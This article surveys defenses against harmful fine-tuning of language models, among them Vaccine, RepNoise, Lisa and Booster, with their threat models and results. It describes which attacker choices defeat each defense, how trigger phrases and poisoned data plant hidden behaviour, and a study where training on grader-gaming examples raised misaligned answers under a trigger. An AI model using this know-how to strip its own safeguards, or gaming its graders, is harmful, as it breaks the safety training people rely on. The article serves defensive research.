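# Defenses against harmful fine-tuning: Vaccine, Representation Noising, Lisa, Booster and related methods

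## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what do the defenses assume about the attacker?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that undoes a language model's safety alignment. Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and stay helpful on harmless ones. Its effects are easy to undo, and since early 2024 researchers have published dozens of methods for preserving them. Four early ones are Vaccine, Representation Noising (RepNoise), Lisa and Booster. They make quite different assumptions about what the attacker can do, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing those assumptions.

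A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. The loss measures how badly the model predicts those answers, and it falls as the model assigns them higher probability. Each training step uses the gradient to find the direction of change in the weights that would lower the loss fastest, then moves the weights a little in that direction, with the learning rate setting how far.

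Safety alignment lowers the loss on refusals. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same procedure to lower the loss on compliant answers to harmful prompts. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a model on harmful answers also lowers its loss on harmful answers it has never seen. The model probably already had the knowledge behind those answers, because *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses or bypasses harmful capabilities without removing them.

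### The findings of late 2023

Several groups found the problem at almost the same time. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists *Shadow Alignment*, from 4 October 2023, as the earliest paper. That paper showed that 100 malicious examples could subvert a model's alignment. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) followed a day later and found that common, harmless datasets can also weaken refusals, though to a lesser extent. By 9 November, other researchers had subverted alignment using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They had also removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface.

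Results for harmless data are less consistent than those for harmful data. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, could not efficiently break alignment with clean data on the three tasks they simulated, and Rosati and colleagues found their models no more harmful after training on several harmless text-generation tasks. However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran attacks under common conditions and again found that purely benign samples compromised safety-trained models. The outcome seems to depend heavily on which harmless examples are used.

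More harmful data in fine-tuning does more damage, and the damage is hard to notice. Huang and colleagues gave Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples for a sentiment-classification task. When all the examples were clean, 1.3% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. This rose to 33.7% when 10% of the examples were harmful (100 examples, the same number as in the 2023 finding) and to 61.7% when 20% were. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed near 93% in both contaminated runs, so a company that checked only the customer's task would not notice the problem.

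### A customer with a dataset, or a stranger with the weights

In a fine-tuning service, a company trains its own model on data that a customer uploads, keeps the weights, and serves the finished model from its own machines. The customer controls only the data. The company picks the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps, and may filter the upload first. Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of customer who might upload harmful material. The first kind, which they consider more common, doesn't check the data. The second wants to frame the company, which cannot easily deny liability because the harmful answers come from its servers.

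An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. The attacker controls everything about the fine-tuning, including the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and even the loss function. A failed attempt uses up only computing time, and the attacker can try again with other settings. The defender can act only before release. The owner of a closed model is in the same position if its weights are stolen. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) places only one real limit on this attacker, a compute budget too small to train a large model from scratch.

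A defense built for a fine-tuning service can give no protection against an attacker who has the weights. Lisa modifies the fine-tuning run itself, so an attacker who runs the fine-tuning will simply leave it out. Vaccine and Booster alter the model beforehand, so any protection they give would remain in the weights. But their experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, which Huang and colleagues favor in their survey because the model learns the customer's task well at that rate and the harmful score does not rise much. Some of the safety in such experiments therefore comes from the provider's choice of learning rate, which an attacker with the weights has no reason to follow. Vaccine gave little protection when Rosati and colleagues attacked it with higher learning rates and more harmful data.

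Researchers disagree about whether the open-weight case is worth defending. Huang and colleagues are pessimistic, asking why anyone would attack a model they run themselves and why the publisher should be held responsible. They also note that a user could pass off an already broken model as a fine-tuned version of the released one, or just train for longer. The objection about motive looks weak unless legal liability is the only harm that counts, since somebody who wants help with phishing or weapons has an obvious reason to attack a private copy. The objection about longer training is much harder to answer. More recent work has nonetheless moved toward assuming a stronger attacker. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) treats control of the fine-tuning settings, within some training budget, as part of any realistic threat model, and tests its method both in a service and on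 open weights.

### What each paper lets the attacker spend

An attacker budget is what a defense assumes the attacker can use: harmful examples, training steps, choice of settings and number of attempts. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes the same service setting as Vaccine and Booster, but RepNoise does not.

| Defense | Who runs the fine-tuning | Attack data in the tests | Settings | Data the defender holds |
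|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Huang and colleagues | Provider | 0–20% harmful, mostly among 500–2,500 examples | Provider chooses | Harmful prompts with safe answers |
| Booster, Huang and colleagues | Provider | 0–20% harmful among 500–2,500 examples | Provider chooses | The same, plus harmful prompts with harmful answers |
| Lisa, Huang and colleagues | Provider | 0–40% harmful in preliminary tests | Provider chooses | Harmful prompts with safe answers |
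| RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues | Attacker | 1,000 or 10,000 examples, all harmful | Three learning rates, 0.00003 to 0.00008 | Paired safe and harmful answers |

The gap is wider than the percentages suggest. Booster's main tests use at most about 250 harmful examples, because the larger datasets contain only 10% harmful data. RepNoise's smallest question-answering attack uses 1,000. The comparison is rough, since Booster's tests usually train on the simulated customer data 20 times, but the two papers clearly measure resistance to different attacks. Even RepNoise's attacker is limited to three learning rates, while a real attacker could try fifty.

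The last column of the table implies a second assumption, which favors the defender. Booster and RepNoise need harmful data to prepare a model against an attack, and in the main experiments this data closely resembles the attacker's. Booster's defender has 5,000 harmful examples drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's, though the individual examples differ. Both sets come from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. Rosati and colleagues concede that real defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps so much with the attacker's. Vaccine needs only the alignment dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers.

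### What would count as a successful defense

The most careful statement of the goal is in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which sets out four conditions.

Resistance can be strong or weak. The defender picks a threshold φ, the most harmfulness it will accept on some measure f. Strong resistance means that f(Mₜ) ≤ φ for every t, where Mₜ is the defended model after t steps of harmful training. Weak resistance requires only that crossing φ take more steps than the attacker can run.

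Stability means that the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means that the defense holds against harmful examples the defender never used. These may come from the same domain, as when the attacker and defender use different samples of toxic text, or from a different domain, which is much harder to defend against. Trainability means that other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the same number of steps. The paper makes trainability optional because a model that nobody could fine-tune would still be safe, but it warns that people with harmless purposes would then press to have the defense removed.

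The same paper calls for testers to sweep the learning rate from too low to learn anything up to high enough to ruin the model, and to design attacks with full knowledge of the defense. It recommends setting φ at the model's harmfulness before any attack. By its standard, a method does not count as a defense if the model is merely less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The headline results for Vaccine and Booster are reductions of this kind, measured against ordinary safety training.

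Most papers report a harmful score and fine-tune accuracy. The harmful score, which tracks resistance, is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marks unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy is how well the fine-tuned model does the customer's legitimate task. It comes closest to measuring trainability, although Huang and colleagues classify it under stability in their survey. Neither metric shows whether a defense generalizes or whether the model has become worse at other tasks.

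Harmful scores are also much safer to compare within one paper than across papers. After safety training and then fine-tuning on clean sentiment data, an undefended Llama2-7B scores 48.6 in the Vaccine paper and 1.3 in the Booster paper. The two papers have the same first author, use the same base model and take their classifier from the same source. They differ in their alignment data and some training settings, which probably accounts for most of the gap. RepNoise reports the classifier's average output on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.74 in that paper does not mean that 74% of answers were unsafe.

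### How the surveys sort the defenses

The survey by Huang and colleagues is the most complete overview of the subject. It first appeared in 2024, and its revised version lists defenses up to February 2026. The lead author, who also created Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "harmful fine-tuning" and "tampering attack", picked 14 seed papers, then looked for later papers that cited them and checked reference lists for others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of keywords and having one person collect the papers may have biased the selection. The survey does not rank the kinds of defense by how well they work against each attack, because the original experiments differ too much.

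Its most useful contribution is to sort defenses by when they act. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster are alignment-stage defenses, which change the safety training and are finished before anyone else fine-tunes the model. Lisa and the simpler practice of mixing safety examples into the customer's data are fine-tuning-stage defenses, which change the customer's training run. People loosely call both kinds fine-tuning defenses, but they differ in reach and cost. A provider pays for an alignment-stage defense once, however many customers follow, but pays for a fine-tuning-stage defense with every request.

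Providers can also screen uploaded data, though a moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let 7.71% of harmful examples through. Other methods repair the model after fine-tuning, for instance by setting the parameters most responsible for harmful answers to zero. The revised survey adds an earlier stage, in which developers filter harmful text out of the original training corpus.

Wang and Luan's 2026 survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, groups harmful fine-tuning with data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) as attacks in which data compromises a model. This grouping helps show which attacks are related, but is less helpful for choosing a defense. A survey by Li and colleagues, also from 2026, focuses more closely on harmful fine-tuning. It divides both attacks and defenses into those before, during and after fine-tuning, and distinguishes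 attackers who can poison the training data, edit the weights, distribute a tampered add-on module, or only use a fine-tuning interface.

They also ran their own experiments, testing defenses from one phase against attacks from another on common models and hardware. Defenses built for a single phase rarely stopped attacks from a different one, and how well they worked depended on the model's architecture and whether it had already had safety training. Some of the tests used models with only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger models.

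## How can a model keep its refusals while it learns from harmful data?

### Vaccine: practicing against drift

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an embedding or internal representation, and passes it to the next layer. Huang and colleagues ran the alignment dataset through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the embeddings had moved. The distance grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, and so did the model's loss on the safe answers. They call this shift harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it breaks the alignment because the shifted embeddings may no longer encode the prompt correctly. The evidence is a correlation, which matters for an objection raised two years later.

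Vaccine simulates the drift during safety training. At each step it finds the small shift in the representations that would do the most damage to the safe answers, then trains the model to give those answers anyway:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here w is the weights, xᵢ and yᵢ are a harmful prompt and its safe answer, N is the number of such pairs, and L is the loss. The perturbation ε is the set of shifts added to the layers' outputs, and the radius ρ caps its total size. The inner maximum picks the worst shift, and the outer minimum trains the weights to withstand it. By treating the loss as roughly linear near the current representations, Huang and colleagues get a formula for the worst shift at layer l:

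εₗ = ρ · gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, gₙ)‖

The vector gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, and the denominator is the norm, or length, of all n layers' gradients joined into one vector. Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have norms 3 and 4. The joint norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so with ρ = 2 the perturbations have norms 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Their joint norm is 2, equal to the radius ρ, and the layer whose output affects the loss more gets the larger perturbation.

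Each training step needs two passes through the model. The first computes gradients, which are used to calculate the perturbations. The second repeats the calculation with the perturbations added, and its gradient updates the weights. For Llama2-7B, this increased the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds and took about 0.1 GB of extra memory.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 sentiment-classification examples, of which 0 to 20% were harmful. Compared with ordinary safety training, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 points and fine-tune accuracy by at most 1.8 points. The largest reduction in harmful score, from 52.6 to 42.8, came when 5% of the examples were harmful, but more than two in five answers to harmful prompts were still unsafe. When 20% were harmful, the reduction was only 3.4 points. The Vaccine model also scored 6.2 points lower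 after fine-tuning on clean data, so some of its advantage has little to do with resisting an attack. On other tasks, the reduction ranged from 3.4 points on school mathematics to 13.8 points on general instructions.

A larger perturbation radius ρ makes the model safer but less accurate on the customer's task. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. The direction of the perturbation also matters. Gradient-based perturbations with ρ = 2 gave a harmful score of 49.0 with accuracy at 93.6%, whereas random noise strong enough to lower accuracy to 73.8% left the harmful score at 56.0.

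Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that perturbing roughly the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers protected it better than perturbing all of them. Their version, T-Vaccine, uses a small harmful dataset to measure each layer's gradient norm. At each step it samples eight layers, favoring those with larger norms, then perturbs and trains them while freezing the rest. Peak memory fell from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. Unlike Vaccine, T-Vaccine requires the defender to have harmful answers, and the experiments used 200 of them.

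### Lisa: alternating between two datasets

A defense applied only before fine-tuning cannot adapt to what the customer does. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Antibody* that such defenses may fail against long fine-tuning runs or high learning rates. Lisa therefore acts during fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues first alternated between training steps on the alignment dataset and steps on the customer's data. With 10% harmful data and 500 steps on each dataset, Llama2-7B had a harmful score of 46.0, compared with 51.6 without alignment steps. But half the computation then goes to data the customer didn't ask for. With 100 alignment steps for every 900 on the customer's data, the score rose to 48.4.

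The likely reason is that 900 steps carry the weights a long way toward a model that fits only the customer's data, and 100 steps can't bring them back. In these lopsided runs the gradient of the two losses combined did not settle near zero, as it would if training were converging on a compromise. Lisa adds a proximal term, a penalty for moving away from the point where the previous phase ended:

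Alignment phase: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

Customer phase: minimize h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

The function f is the loss on the alignment dataset, and h is the loss on the customer's data. The weights wₜ come from the last customer phase, and w̃ₜ₊₁ from the alignment phase that has just ended. The penalty quadruples when the weights move twice as far. Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to Vaccine's radius.

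Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if ρ is larger than L, a bound on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and some further technical conditions hold. Convergence means that ‖∇f(w̃) + ∇h(w)‖ goes to zero, so the gradients from the two datasets cancel out. The result supports using the penalty but doesn't guarantee safety, because the customer's harmful examples are part of h and affect the weights at which the gradients cancel.

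Lisa was tested on four tasks with Mistral-7B and 10% harmful data. The table also includes the simpler method of mixing safety examples into the customer's data.

| Task | Harmful score: no defense | Mixing | Lisa | Accuracy (%): no defense | Mixing | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 51.2 | 43.9 | 39.8 | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 52.4 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
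| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 46.9 | 46.1 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 28.0 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 38.5 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 41.4 |

Lisa lowered the harmful score on every task, by 5.4 to 11.9 points, and average accuracy hardly changed. Mathematics accuracy fell in other models, from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama2-7B and from 6.6% to 2.4% for the smaller OPT-2.7B.

Most of the protection seems to come from the penalty. On Llama2-7B, the average harmful score across several harmful ratios was 46.1 with alternation alone, 32.5 with the penalty alone, and 39.6 with both. But the penalty alone kept the model so close to its starting point that accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 87.0%, and adding alternation restored it to 94.8%. Lisa can also be combined with Vaccine, which lowered the average harmful score to 32.9.

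With Lisa, each customer's fine-tuning run took 8.3% longer per 1,000 steps than ordinary fine-tuning and needed about 3 GB more memory. By default, a tenth of the steps trained the model on the alignment dataset.

### Mixing in safety examples

Mixing requires no new training algorithm. The provider adds harmful prompts with safe answers to the customer's data and trains the model on both. As the table shows, this helped a lot on the two classification tasks and very little on the other two.

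In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many safety examples a model needs by adding between 100 and 2,000 of them to 20,000 general instructions and training base LLaMA and Falcon models on the mix. Without safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without hurting standard benchmark scores. With 2,000, however, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The general instructions were ordinary ones, so these results show how much data it takes to teach refusals, and a dataset that contains an attack may require more.

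Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, applied the idea to models that read images as well as text. Developers usually build these by fine-tuning a safety-trained language model on image tasks, which weakens its refusals. Some of the training data was harmful, but removing it restored only part of the lost safety. The researchers then created VLGuard, about 3,000 safety-training pairs, and mixed it into the training data of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, where it made up 0.3% of the total. The model then answered 0.9% of unsafe instructions about harmless images, down from 87.5%.

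Needless refusals doubled, from 8.8% to 17.6% of safe but alarming-sounding prompts. This was still below the 26% that the underlying language model refused before any image training. Including ordinary data greatly reduces these refusals. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on safety examples alone, it refused 58.4% of the safe prompts, and adding 5,000 ordinary examples reduced this to 19.2%.

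Too many safety examples make a model overcautious, so a provider wants each one to have more effect. *Backdoor-enhanced safety alignment*, which Wang and colleagues describe in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), needs only a very small set of them. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches on a behavior planted in training. Attackers normally use backdoors to cause harm, but here the provider plants one that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The method preserved much more of the model's alignment than the baseline defense and did not hurt performance on the customer's task, though it adds a little training to each fine-tuning request. The provider must control the prompt, because anyone running the model privately could leave the trigger out.

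Safety examples also protect better when they resemble the requests the model will face. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions protected less well against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions. Zong and colleagues found that text-only safety examples barely helped with harmful requests about images.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those in the style it was trained on. This may partly explain why only some harmless datasets weaken refusals.

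SafeStyle rewrites 50 safety examples in the style of the customer's data and adds them to the training set. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 10,000 poem requests, the share of harmful poem requests it complied with rose by 39.4 percentage points with no defense and by 16.6 with ordinary safety examples, but fell by 1.5 with SafeStyle. SafeStyle was safest in 17 of 18 combinations of model and style, the exception being code requests on Gemma. Its lead was much smaller on real datasets with varied styles. On Dolly-15K, ordinary safety examples cut the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests by 3.7 points and SafeStyle cut it by 4.5. All the customer data in these tests was harmless, so they show that SafeStyle prevents accidental damage, but a deliberate attack may be harder to stop.

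### Can clean data make things worse?

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which diluting harmful training data with clean examples made a model more misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, each with a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones under a normal prompt, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate under the normal prompt was only 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would have found almost nothing.

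Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the same kind of task with the same trigger, in this case the unusual prompt. Training could link the bad behavior to either and tends to link it to the task. Clean examples show the task without the bad behavior, which leaves the trigger as the better predictor. A simple regression model captures this:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

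L is the fraction of the behavior that appears when the trigger is present, and p and m are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In the corresponding experiment, the planted behavior was answering in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael, and its rate rose from 0% to 72%.

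This doesn't show that safety mixing backfires, because the clean examples were ordinary answers without refusals and the language models were small. The effect also depended on the trigger, disappearing in all nine versions of the German experiment that Clarke and colleagues ran without it. In a typical attack, harmful examples do damage even without clean data.

Still, the finding probably limits how far a provider can trust mixing. An attacker could put the same phrase in every harmful example. If the provider's refusals answer similar prompts without the phrase, the model might learn from the contrast to misbehave when the phrase appears. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which benign data suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples. A low harmful score on ordinary prompts would not rule out either problem.

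### Getting around a limit on drift

Vaccine and Lisa both assume that a model stays safe if its representations or weights stay close to those of its aligned version. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far it could move. With a limit on the representations, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 between steps 120 and 480, while drift stayed at about 35 on the paper's scale. With a limit on the weights, the score rose from 8 to 73 between steps 60 and 600, even though the distance from the aligned model shrank slightly. Learning a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far.

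Because a model has billions of weights, many different models lie at the same short distance from the aligned one, and some of them are harmful. Lu and colleagues also confined training to one random direction at the input of each small added matrix, and harmful behavior came back in every trial. Blocking a few harmful directions is therefore unlikely to be enough.

This is strong evidence that low drift doesn't guarantee safety, and it undermines the causal explanation behind Vaccine. It is weaker evidence against the methods themselves. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate drift but doesn't limit the drift, and Lisa keeps returning to training on safe answers as well as limiting how far the weights move, so either could help for reasons other than the one given in its paper.

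Lu and colleagues propose to constrain only the last representation before the model chooses a word. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying this final hidden state with a fixed vector for that word, so no later layer can undo a constraint placed there. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, first records the aligned model's final state at the end of a few harmful prompts, called anchors. Fine-tuning then minimizes

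L_task + λ · (1/K) Σₖ ‖h(xₖ) − h_ref(xₖ)‖²

where L_task is the loss on the customer's data, xₖ is one of K anchors, h_ref is the recorded state, h is the current one, and λ sets the strength of the constraint.

On Llama3.1-8B with 10% harmful data, eight anchors cut the average harmful score over the same four kinds of task from 70.7 to 5.7, while average accuracy stayed at 78%. Training took about 7% longer. A single anchor did almost as well on the sentiment task, apparently because harmful prompts cluster in the final representation, well away from harmless ones. The constraint worked far better at the last layer, where the harmful score was 5.8, than at layer 30 of 32, where it was 55.9. The defense also worked against a planted trigger. The harmful score on triggered prompts was 4.7 with the defense and 65.7 without it.

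These are much larger gains than Vaccine or Lisa showed in their original tests, but the anchors, the attacker's examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails. Although the three sets were separate, very different harmful requests might fall outside the cluster that the anchors protect. The method also needs a model that already refuses reliably, since it can only preserve the behavior it recorded. Like Lisa, it works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it.

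## How can a model be made hard to train on harmful data?

RepNoise and Booster both build protection into the model before fine-tuning. RepNoise is designed to destroy the internal representations a model needs to produce harmful answers. Booster is designed to reduce how much the model learns from each step of training on harmful data.

### RepNoise: replacing harmful representations with noise

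RepNoise is based on the premise that ordinary safety training hides harmful knowledge without removing it. Rosati and colleagues found some support for this using linear probes, simple classifiers used to distinguish harmful from harmless text based only on a model's representations. The probes did no better on Llama-2-7B-chat after harmful fine-tuning than before, so the fine-tuning probably added little new knowledge.

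The defender needs harmful questions that each have both a harmful and a safe answer. Training then minimizes a loss with three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The first part, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's normal performance. ℓ_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training raises it. The weights α and β set the balance between the parts (the paper's pseudocode swaps the two symbols). RepNoise applies the noise and ascent parts at every layer but skips the words of the question, because the model still has to understand a question to refuse it.

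The reason for adding noise comes from information theory. Call the harmful text X, the model's representation of it Z, and the output Y. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. The output depends on the text only through the representation, so it cannot reveal more about the text than the representation does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

If the model's representation Z of a harmful text X looked like the same random noise whatever the text was, the mutual information I(X; Z) would be zero and the model would have nothing to base a harmful answer on. Raising the loss on harmful answers doesn't achieve this by itself, because the last layers can learn to suppress harmful words while earlier layers keep the information needed to produce them.

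Rosati and colleagues also offer a theorem that harmful training is least likely to succeed from the starting weights with the lowest I(X; Z). The proof uses a simplified model of training that omits randomness, among other things, so the theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

There is a further gap between the theory and the method. The theory measures distance from noise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which requires the full probability distribution of harmful representations. A defender has only samples, so RepNoise uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples:

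MMD² = mean k(z, z′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 · mean k(z, n)

Here z and z′ are harmful representations, n and n′ are samples of noise, and k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. When the two sets are well mixed, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. But a low MMD doesn't guarantee low mutual information, because the representations can look like noise as a set while each one can still be matched to the text that produced it.

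### How well RepNoise worked for its authors

The main RepNoise defense used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. The strongest of the main attacks used 10,000 harmful examples and a learning rate of 0.00008. After this attack, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 without a defense and 0.12 with RepNoise. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, went from 0.46 to 0.45. The defended model also learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original did. But it became more cautious, fully answering 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

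In these attacks, the attacker trained on the same examples as the defender, which is the easiest case to defend. RepNoise still worked when Rosati and colleagues gave the defender 5,000 examples and the attacker a different 5,000, and scores were no higher than 0.12. They also withheld five types of harm from the defense, including violence and privacy violations, and attacked with 1,000 examples of each. Scores were at most 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model.

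To find out which layers mattered, they repeated the defense with some of the model's 32 layers frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 10 left no protection, with scores of 0.72 or 0.73 in all three attacks tested. With layers 10 to 20 frozen, the defense stopped only the weakest attack, and freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. The protection therefore seems to depend on changes to the early layers. However, freezing only the last layer let the score reach 0.67 in one attack, which doesn't fit this pattern and may reflect random variation between runs.

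It is less clear that RepNoise works by removing information. Probes were significantly less accurate on an early version of the defended model. On the version used for the main results, which resisted attacks better, their average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant.

Rosati and colleagues also report many ways to make the defense fail. The table shows the results of testing each change to the defense against the strongest main attack.

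| What changed | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 |
| Attack: learning rate raised to 0.0003 | 0.74 |
| Attack: 100 examples from another dataset, HEX-PHI | 0.74 |
| Defense: learning rate doubled to 0.00004 | 0.74 |
| Defense: two passes over the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| Defense: 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.73 |
| Defense: two other random seeds | 0.75 and 0.77 |

An attacker could also succeed at the original learning rate by training on the 10,000 examples twice. The HEX-PHI result is probably the most worrying, since that dataset also consists of harmful questions and the attack needed only 100 of them. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples scored 0.06. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI examples to the defense lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.01, so RepNoise can protect against new material once the defender has samples of it. But defending with BeaverTails made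 a weak attack with toxic text more effective, raising the toxicity score from 0.40 to 0.63.

The results for random seeds are also a practical problem. A seed only fixes the random choices made in training, so a developer could follow the recipe exactly and still get a model with little resistance to a strong attack. The developer would have to attack the model to find out. Low scores need checking too, because some defended models, especially in the Qwen family, produced gibberish after the attack instead of continuing to refuse, though gibberish would still frustrate an attacker.

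### Booster: slowing harmful training down

Booster doesn't try to remove harmful knowledge. During safety training, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the resulting fall in the harmful loss:

min over w of f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α · ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here f is the loss on the alignment dataset, h is the loss on the harmful dataset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing the gradient of h, ∇h(w), by its norm gives the simulated step a fixed length α. Over a short step, the harmful loss falls by roughly the slope times the distance, so the bracketed term is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖. Booster therefore favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

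Suppose a defense reduces the norm of the harmful loss gradient, ‖∇h‖, from 2 to 0.4. A plain gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights a distance of η‖∇h‖ down a slope of ‖∇h‖, so it lowers the loss by about η‖∇h‖². With η = 0.01, the defense shrinks this drop 25-fold, from 0.04 to 0.0016. The loss still falls, though, and an attacker can take more steps or raise the learning rate.

The 25-fold advantage also depends on the optimizer. AdamW, which Huang and colleagues used, scales each step according to the size of recent gradients. On purely harmful data, this would bring the advantage closer to fivefold. In a fine-tuning service, the customer's harmless examples also affect the scaling, so small harmful gradients should change the model less.

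RepNoise's theorem suggests almost the opposite, since in its proof larger harmful gradients indicate that harmful weights are harder to reach. Both proofs of concept lowered harmfulness, but gradient size alone can't explain both results.

Calculating the exact gradient of Booster's penalty would require second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Booster leaves them out and uses a simpler update:

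w ← w − η · (∇f(w) + λ · [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)])

where w′ is the model after the simulated harmful step. Each update needs three gradients: one on alignment data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data at w′. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and about 8.5 GB more memory.

Huang and colleagues compared Booster with ordinary safety training on Llama2-7B:

| Customer's data | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Booster |
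|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| Sentiment, 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| Sentiment, 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3 | 50.9 |
| News topics, 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval), 700 examples, 10% harmful | 40.7 | 36.7 |

In the first test, accuracy on the sentiment task was about 93% with or without Booster. The defense was much weaker in longer training runs, as one would expect from a method that slows harmful learning without preventing it. With 2,500 examples, the harmful share was still 10%, but training took 2.5 times as many steps. The AlpacaEval run went over its data 100 times, versus 20 for the other tasks, which may partly explain why Booster helped so little there.

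Booster leaves harmful answers fairly likely before fine-tuning starts, so the model's safety depends on their not becoming much likelier during it. Ordinary safety training raised the model's loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. Huang and colleagues call this a strange phenomenon and don't fully explain it.

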